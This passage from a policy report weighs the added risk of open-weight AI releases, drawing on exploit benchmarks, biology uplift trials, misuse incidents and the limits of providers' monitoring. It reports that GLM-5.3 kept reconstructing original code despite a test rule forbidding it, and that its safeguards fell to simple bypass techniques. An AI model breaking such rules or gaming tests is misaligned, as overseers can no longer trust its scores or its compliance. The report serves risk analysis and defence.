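On exploits, the scores mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating Kimi K3's gain over GLM-5.2. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants. The institutes used ExploitBench, which also supplied the first row of the table above. It is a public set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. (CAISI's report had GLM-5.2 at 21%, so differences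 of a few points mean little.) But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on 20 of them on average. For an attacker who needs a finished exploit, eight more points of partial credit may make no difference.

### GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos Preview

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back its weights for two weeks of safety work. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's own test results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of handling known software flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%, but on ExploitBench it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. In a six-hour test of building attacks, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. By these figures, the model is level with the frontier on one kind of cyber test and far behind on another. Differences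 like this are why Kapoor and colleagues objected to treating "cybersecurity risk" as a single category.

Compared with earlier open-weight models, though, 54.4% is a large improvement, more than double GLM-5.2's score two months before. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

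Anthropic followed on 29 September by comparing GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind one of April's jumps. In Anthropic's count, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview built 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and that defenders can benefit as well.

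Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, and customers who believe that downloadable rivals are dangerous have a reason to pay for its models instead. This interest is a stronger reason to doubt its claims about safeguards than its finding that GLM-5.3 performed about as well as Mythos Preview. That finding is unflattering to Anthropic, because a rival's free model matched one it had thought too risky for general release. It also agrees with other testers' results. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to Z.AI's figure for GLM-5.3. On safeguards, Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's in most simulated attempts and failed against Claude's.

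The significance of this parity depends on who could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic never put it on general sale, but gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Without GLM-5.3, a criminal's best option was therefore an older open-weight model or a closed one with its filters on, and GLM-5.3 offered criminals much more capability than either. A government with its own models, or a defender who already had Mythos Preview, gained much less from the release.

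The lag gave those defenders about four months to repair software before a similar ability became available to everyone. A release's effect can also be measured by how much sooner it makes an ability available. If another developer would have published an equal model three months later, GLM-5.3 added three months of exposure rather than a permanent increase. Nobody can know whether that would have happened, but it is plausible given how fast open-weight models improved between June and August.

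GLM-5.3 looks less advanced on longer attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents, in which each stage depends on the one before. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has had from an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that closed models had begun to make the same kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

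The measured lags for the two GLM models, then, run from four months to perhaps eight:

| Open-weight model | What the test covered | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | general ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
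| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | complete exploits | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | 13 multi-stage attacks | GPT-5.2 or a later model | up to 8 months |

### What developers put into the training

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. It is nevertheless much better at building exploits, probably because Z.AI set out to make it so. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites Z.AI's statement that GLM-5.3 starts from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvement came from later training. Z.AI more than doubled the model's exploit score with two months of further work.

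The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain Kimi K3's weakness at the same task. Nobody outside Moonshot can check this. A model could plausibly learn the early stages of an attack this way but not the last, hardest one.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a developer can keep a dangerous ability out of a model by filtering its training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and for some of them they first removed text on the parts of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models knew far less about those topics and did just as well on unrelated tests. Retraining that undoes a model's refusals cannot uncover knowledge it never learned, and the filtered models' ignorance survived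 much more hostile retraining than earlier protections had.

The experiment has some serious limits. The models were small even by 2025 standards, and the tests of dangerous knowledge were only proxies. Most importantly, a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a web search. This matters because web browsing accounted for much of the improvement in biology scores in the gpt-oss study.

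Partly filtering the training data may also achieve very little. OpenAI screened hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other sets of biology text. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on those sets in full, and the two did about equally well in biology. Halving a very large amount of text still leaves a lot of it, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a developer has to remove the relevant material almost completely.

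Filtering would probably be harder to apply to hacking. How to make a particular pathogen is a narrow subject that most users will never ask about, but finding and exploiting software flaws draws on a general understanding of code, which many people want from a model. A developer of a coding model can decline to add the kind of practice that Z.AI added, but it can't easily remove that understanding.

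### Simulated networks and real ones

The simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-run company's. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for triggering an alarm. Its builders included a route to the end, and the attacker starts inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore read Kimi K3's one success as a sign only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it access. A small firm or a rural hospital may well fit that description, but a bank should not.

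Test scores can also reflect memory as well as skill. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it spot the change or confirm a suspicion. Irregular had seen closed models do this too. This would not help an attacker targeting a company's private code. In a separate test that expressly prohibited reconstructing the original code, GLM-5.3 continued to do it, so its score was a poor measure of both its skill and its compliance with the rule.

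Even a real discovery can be far from usable. noze points out that the researchers behind the test on which GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 had once collected 759 program crashes, from which people sorting by hand confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes. Z.AI's own record is more impressive. It lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and is the best evidence so far that the model can help defenders.

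Tests can also underestimate open models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. People who download a model can keep building better tools for it for years, so a test result from the week of release is closer to a minimum than a maximum for what the model can do.

In all of these tests, a researcher rather than an attacker points the model at a target. Evidence of whether GLM-5.3 has led to real attacks has to come from incident records. Biology tests are even further from measuring real harm, because the work takes place in a laboratory. A model that spots the mistake in a written procedure may help a beginner in the lab a great deal or very little.

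## Trials of whether models help people beyond web search

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps the person using it. Researchers give some people a model as well as the web, give others only the web, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. The difference is the uplift, which corresponds to the bracketed term in the formula for added harm when the baseline is older technology. Most published trials concern biology, where the worry is that a model could replace years of training.

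### Two studies from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial at the research organisation RAND in which twelve teams of three researchers played terrorists or mercenaries planning an attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Nobody did laboratory work. Eight experts in biology or security then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9.

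Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur 64% of the time. The people on a team mattered more. Two extra teams who knew little about biology or language models scored 1.25 and 2.12 even with a model. Another extra team, skilled at getting around models' refusals, scored highest, at 5.24, but owed this mainly to careful reading of published research. Its plan also skipped a review stage that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

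OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study with a shorter task. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4. It raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

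The US government went further in NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 study, and stated that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over what people could find on the internet. One reason for this view was that dangerous information was already easy to find. Mouton and colleagues judged that the models' worrying answers mostly repeated what was online, and OpenAI thought that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold an attacker back.

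The studies were too small to support such a firm conclusion. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. RAND's four internet-only teams scored between 2.99 and 4.32, so a study of twelve teams had little chance of detecting a half-point effect. OpenAI warned that standard significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, although missing a real danger could do far more harm. According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

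### Beginners in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could carry out the work, which neither of the studies above did. Its participants, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab, had three days to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, chance alone would give the ChatGPT users a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear.

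The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial in summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without models for eight weeks. Together, their tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. The other group could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

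Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with individual tasks and steps than with completing all three tasks. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the people with models succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This kind of help is useful to trainees, but it could also help an attacker.

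Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The trial was imprecise because so few people finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

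### Beginners at a computer

The gains were much larger on computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Access to several models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

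The design was less strict than Active Site's. The researchers randomly assigned 47 of the participants, all with a technical background, to work with or without models. The other ten alternated between the two from task to task. A few participants also found some of the test questions online.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, studied written attack plans, as RAND had, but on a far larger scale. For Amazon and its partner Nemesys Insights, they recruited 527 people with little relevant training to each plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some had only public tools such as a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model.

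Uplift counted as material only if some score rose by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard, although experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the biological cases. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without making a beginner's plan much better than one based on a web search.

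### Why the results differ

| Trial | Models | Participants | Task | Change with a model | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | summer 2023 | 12 teams of researchers | attack plans | −0.22 on a 9-point scale | no |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2023) | 50 experts, 50 students | written answers | +0.88 and +0.25 out of 10 | no |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | 10 beginners | three days of lab work | from 1 in 5 to 3 in 5 | no |
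| Hong and colleagues | mid-2025 | 153 beginners | eight weeks of lab work | from 6.6% to 5.2% | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | mid-2025 | 57 beginners | computer problems | from about 5% to 17% | yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | unreleased model | 527 people with little training | attack plans | material for radiological only | for radiological |

The kind of task probably explains most of the gap between the two mid-2025 trials, which used many of the same models. A participant in a computer task can copy a good answer straight from the model, but one in a laboratory still has to handle the cells without contaminating them and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it could show them how to do the work. In an early version of the set-up at Los Alamos, a ChatGPT with vision and voice kept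 telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

A model also adds less when people already have the information they need. Zhang and colleagues found a gain on every test except a virology problem for which they had given everyone the key research paper. People without models scored 58% and people with them scored 53%, though faults in how the researchers ran that test make the result less certain.

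Skill affects how much of a model's knowledge a person can use. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices who could consult models scored 25%. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts ask more precise questions and are better at noticing wrong answers. For similar reasons, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) expects people with basic university training in biology to gain more than complete beginners, but there is little direct evidence for this. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained over three times as much as students, but the experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the public version and spent some time trying to get round its safeguards. In Active Site's trial, earlier biology experience made no clear difference to how much the models helped with growing cells, but nearly all the participants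 were beginners.

The effect of newer models is harder to isolate because the tasks changed along with the models. Anthropic's own small trials allow a comparison within one generation. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 2.53 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70, according to Gupta and colleagues. Neither laboratory trial used a model released after August 2025, so both probably understate how much today's models would help.

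### From a model's uplift to a release's

Even if a model clearly helps people, publishing its weights may add nothing, because the added effect depends on how much closed models block, as in the fraud example. In the computer trial, participants with model access used closed models with safeguards, and 90% of them gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. An equally good open-weight model would probably have added little for people like them.

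Both mid-2025 trials included OpenAI's o3. The altered gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues tested in August 2025 was about level with o3 in biology, so the trials' results are a rough guide to what people could do with a model they can now download.

Amazon's study first found uplift for radiological attacks. The company then retrained the model on examples of that misuse and updated its content filter, and a repeat test no longer found material uplift. People who had the weights could remove both measures, so the first result would be the better guide for an open release.

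None of these trials randomly assigned some people to an open-weight model and others to a safeguarded closed one. The nearest is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model. It compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3 in a small planning exercise without laboratory work, and found no statistically significant difference. Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to publish one more set of weights, but the trial included no closed model for comparison. A small trial is also likely to miss a real difference, so a developer that treats a null result as clearance to release has little reason to run a larger trial.

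Settling the question would take a trial with three groups, assigned at random:

- people with web search only;
- people with web search and a closed model, with its usual filters and account bans in force;
- people with web search and an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the search-only group succeed, compared with 16% of the group with the closed model and 20% of the group with the open-weight model. The open-weight model would then raise the success rate by ten percentage points over search alone, but by only four over the closed model. The closed group could do best if its model were several months ahead and had weak safeguards. A fourth group with last year's open-weight model would show how much of the gain people could already get from public weights.

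The task would be difficult to choose because it has to be harmless. A closed model's safeguards are not meant to block harmless requests, so the trial would not test them. The provider could solve this by setting its filters to treat the stand-in task as forbidden. The trial would also have to last for weeks, to give the provider time to notice suspicious accounts. Some of the open-weight group should have to find and set up the model themselves, since that step may stop many beginners.

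The other obstacle is the number of people needed. If 6.6% of people succeed without help, as in Active Site's trial, a study needs about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Three groups would require nearly 1,000 people and, at Active Site's 156 hours per person, about 150,000 hours of laboratory time. Detecting a smaller difference between the closed and open-weight groups would take even more people. Scoring the steps people complete would make a smaller trial workable, but someone who gets further through a procedure may still fail to finish it.

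## Recorded misuse of open and closed models

Incident records show what people have done with a model outside supervised trials, but rarely what they would have done without it. An incident adds to the marginal effect of open weights only if the culprit would have done less well with a closed model or an older tool. Incidents involving sexual images come closest to meeting that condition.

### Sexual images from open models

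In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights in general, but it was much firmer about sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, a chapter of the same study, concludes that open-weight image generators add to the risk of such images beyond what closed models and older technology already pose.

The image generators are small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of those that NTIA discusses, has 860 million weights, less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss-20b. A user can fine-tune such a model on photographs of one person at little or no cost, then make as many images of that person as they like. The provider of a closed model can refuse requests for such images. Before these models existed, making a realistic fake took a lot of time and skill with photo-editing software, and most synthetic child abuse imagery was drawn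 in a cartoon style. NTIA feared that the volume of images would overwhelm the moderators and police who handle reports.

Later evidence from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, supports most of this. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), a few dozen photographs and an ordinary home computer are enough to make a custom model of a particular child. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, some trained to reproduce the faces of known abuse victims. The files are small and work offline, so taking them down from one site does little to stop their use.

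The offenders' behaviour is the best evidence that openness itself matters. IWF calls open models their "tool of choice", and some forums it monitors ban members who try to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the provider might trace them. For these people, a closed service is a poor alternative even when its filters fail. In terms of the fraud example, they count as blocked because the risk of being traced deters them, so an open release adds almost the full difference between the new model and the old tools.

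*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also describes modified open-weight generators as the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images, though it relies partly on IWF's earlier work. IWF's observation applies only to the forums it watches, and people who make such images with commercial apps may never visit those forums.

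The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders may have moved to video, or IWF analysts may simply have come across fewer stills.

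The number of still images then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 2026 pace is also about 1.8 times that of 2024, which is a fairer comparison because 2025 was a low year for stills. AI-generated material is still a relatively small share of all the illegal content IWF acts on.

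Victims are also reporting more fakes. British children can ask IWF to help remove sexual images of themselves, and since 2025 they have been able to say if they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives 397 reports of suspected fakes for 2025 and 420 for the first six months of 2026. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and part of the rise may come from more children using the new option.

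None of these counts separates open models from closed ones. They show that the harm is real and probably growing, but the case for blaming open weights rests on what offenders use and discuss. Fake nudes that teenagers make of classmates are harder to attribute to one type of model. In South Korea in 2024, such images spread through more than 200 schools and universities, and teenagers made up over 80% of those arrested, according to IWF. Many teenagers use "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. NTIA describes apps of this kind as built on open models. If so, the release of those models made the apps possible, even though the teenagers used only an online service.

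### Taylor Swift and Grok

Closed models have also produced sexual images of real people. In early 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. Their makers had used a closed model and bypassed its safeguards. NTIA treated the case as an exception and said that open models generated most such content, but gave no figure for their share.

Two years later a closed service produced sexual images on a far larger scale. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that edits photographs on request and posts the results publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images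 from Grok in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual:

| Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* (Conger and colleagues) | two AI models sorted 525,000 images, with some checks by hand | at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | random sample of 20,000 images | about 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |
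| AI Forensics | over 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The estimates are closer than they seem. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. That is about 43% of all the images, close to the *Times* figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a broader definition that included men and children.

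The estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because the Center scaled it up from only 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The Center's 23,000 and IWF's 8,029 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Grok did three times as much harm in under two weeks as every other AI tool did in a year. IWF's analysts assess each item against the criminal law, while the Center's definition of sexualised included underwear and swimwear. Grok's public images were far more numerous but milder on average, whereas 65% of the AI videos that IWF found in 2025 fell into the gravest legal category. However, Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites an IWF finding that people had also used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

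The scale of Grok's misuse owed a lot to its setting. Anyone on X could make a request under a stranger's photograph, and the reply appeared publicly straight away. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Its users had to seek out the forum and learn its tools. For a casual user of X in the first week of January, a downloadable generator would have added almost nothing, because Grok, a closed service, already did what they asked.

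A company can still change a closed service after release, but nobody can change every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it stopped the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Governments could put pressure on the company, and some lifted their bans on Grok after it added safety measures, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

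Grok's app and website continued to generate sexual images in private after X restricted the public account. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Open weights therefore help most those committed offenders who want anonymity and custom models that depict particular victims. For people who act on impulse, how much open weights add depends on how well the most convenient closed service blocks misuse at the time.

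### Cyberattacks

The public record of AI-assisted hacking contains more detail about closed models than open ones, largely because OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of criminals and state-backed groups misusing their services. Attackers have also used open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, malware that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. Once on a computer, LameHug sent written requests to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. CERT-UA linked LameHug, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28.

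Open weights probably made little difference to the LameHug attack. A competent programmer could have written the commands in advance, since they gathered information about the computer and copied documents. The attackers also did not get the privacy of running the model on their own hardware, because the malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, where a company could have seen the requests.

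Models with fewer safeguards are easy to find. Casper and colleagues cite thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to remove safeguards, and some tuned for malicious work. A download alone doesn't show what someone intends to do with the model, since a novelist or a security tester may also want one that never refuses.

GLM-5.3 increased the potential harm from misuse of open models because it can build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues published their warning about it on 29 September 2026, a month after Z.AI released the weights.

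Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, replied on 6 October in a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. According to Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), he argued that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, which weakens the case for banning open models. Lambert is asking for evidence of harm rather than of ability, which any claim about a marginal effect eventually needs.

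Attacks that use open models are hard to attribute. If a criminal runs a model on their own machines to find a flaw and write the exploit, the victim sees only the exploit. LameHug was unusually easy to trace because the malware contained its prompts to the model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe warned that attackers could use GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to find unknown flaws "in the shadows" and to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision.

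How much a month of silence proves depends on how often an attack would become public and be traced to its model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carried out 100 serious attacks with GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Victims discovered 30% of them in that time and made 20% of those public, and investigators could name the model in 5% of the public cases. The expected number of attributed attacks is then:

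*100 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.3*

With 100 attacks, the chance of seeing none is about 74%. With 1,000, the expected number seen is 3, and the chance of seeing none falls to about 5%. On these assumptions, Lambert's evidence counts against a very large number of attacks but hardly at all against a hundred.

The difficulty of identifying which model each attacker used cannot explain a lack of evidence indefinitely, because a large enough increase in successful attacks should appear in total break-ins, ransom payments and insurance claims. Those totals would include attacks that used closed models or no model, but a sharp rise soon after a major open release would still suggest that the release contributed, especially if closed providers saw no similar rise in misuse of their own services.

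Later evidence, from October, does little to settle the question. A run of critical software flaws came to light that month, including the PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell and others in the code-hosting software GitLab, and people began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) describes the disclosures as the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize", but suggests that the strain on emergency responders is a sign that the system is working. He also discounts a large suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as a sign of new harm, because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks.

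Open-weight models may help attackers most after developers disclose and fix a software flaw. Once a fix is public, an attacker can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw, use a model such as GLM-5.3 to build a working attack, and aim it at sites that have not updated. The release could plausibly lead to harm this way, but the public evidence from October does not show how often attackers have done this.

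### Political deepfakes and disinformation

People have made political fakes with both open and closed models. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice, made with a closed voice-cloning service, told them not to vote in the primary. In India, campaigners used open models to make synthetic videos and address voters by name. NTIA notes that, by some accounts after the election, the feared confusion did not occur and the technology mainly helped politicians speak to people in more of the country's languages.

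NTIA says that open models have introduced some marginal risk to elections, but also that they may not make political deepfakes much worse, because closed models can already produce them. Both statements can be true if the added risk is small. They date from 2024, and voice and video models have improved a great deal since.

Another reason to expect a small effect on disinformation, some researchers argue, is that making false content was never the main obstacle. A propagandist who can already write 1,000 posts a day but get only 50 of them in front of real readers gains no readers from a model that writes 100,000. The counterargument is that enough posts could overwhelm the moderators who block the rest, and that a model can help foreign operators write more convincingly for a local audience. NTIA found the assessments mixed.

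The difficulty of reaching a large audience limits the harm from propaganda more than the harm from fake sexual images. A fake speech has to reach many voters to change an election, while a fake nude can devastate a teenager after being shared in one class chat. Open image generators therefore have a much larger effect on sexual image abuse than on propaganda.

### Who sees the misuse

The recorded cases came to light in quite different ways:

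| Case | Type of model | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images on dark-web forums | mostly open | analysts read the offenders' discussions |
| Taylor Swift images, 2024 | closed | the images spread in public |
| Biden voice calls, 2024 | closed | voters answered the phone |
| LameHug, 2025 | open, on a hosted service | the malware contained its requests to the model |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | closed | Grok posted them on X |

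People noticed most of these cases because the output was public or the tool left traces. A voice clone that fools one pensioner, or an exploit written at home, may involve no public output and leave no traces. The provider of a closed model may still have a log of the misuse, but if the culprit ran a model on their own computer, nobody else has one. Casper and colleagues describe the spread, use and effects of open-weight models as hard to track.

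Counting published incidents therefore tends to make closed models look worse than they are relative to open ones. Suppose 1,000 people misuse each kind of model, and the public learns of 5% of the closed cases but only 0.1% of the open ones. The record would show 50 closed incidents and one open incident, despite equal misuse. The real percentages are unknown, so nobody can simply correct for the difference. The IWF faces the same problem with child abuse images. It believes many more custom models exist than it can find, because offenders keep them on private devices or share them through encrypted networks.

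The record for closed models also has gaps. Outsiders could count the images Grok posted on X because they were public, but only xAI can count what people made in its app. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, and that the platform blocked research into it by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. The public learns from a provider's logs only if the provider examines them and publishes what it finds.

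## What monitoring of closed models catches and misses

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish accounts of people they have caught misusing their models. These accounts are the best test so far of the disputed claim that the monitoring advantage of closed models is mostly theoretical. If the claim is true, a developer who publishes weights gives up little protection, because closed providers weren't stopping much misuse.

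For monitoring to prevent harm, a provider has to succeed at four things. It has to see the use, either as it happens or in a log. It has to recognise the use as misuse, and it has to act before the harm occurs. Finally, it has to keep the user from returning under another name or carrying on with another model. A failure at any point undoes the rest, so the shares multiply:

*share of misuse prevented = share seen × share recognised × share stopped in time × share of users who neither return nor switch*

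In an invented example, a provider sees 80% of misuse, recognises 80% of what it sees and stops 80% of what it recognises by banning users, 80% of whom stay away. It prevents about 41% of misuse. If only 10% of banned users stay away and the other rates are unchanged, it prevents about 5%. This percentage is roughly the blocking rate in the earlier fraud example, which determined how much an open release added.

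Delay is less of a problem for filters than for bans, because a filter can refuse a request when it arrives, while a ban usually follows an investigation that may take days or weeks.

### Whose requests are in the log

Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. A filter can in principle still check each request as it arrives, but an investigator who becomes suspicious later has no past requests or answers to review.

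Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a platform that used such an arrangement to hide its users' activity. The platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its Claude models. Anthropic investigated after its biology filter blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

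Resellers cause a similar problem by buying access to a model and selling it to people the provider has never dealt with. Anthropic found one reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If the provider bans such an account for one customer's conduct, every customer loses access through it, and the provider may never learn who they were.

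The log can also lead the provider to the wrong person. Customers' software identifies itself to the provider with a key, which works like a password. Criminals who steal a key can use the model at the customer's expense, and their activity appears under the customer's name. Several of the groups that Anthropic investigated did this.

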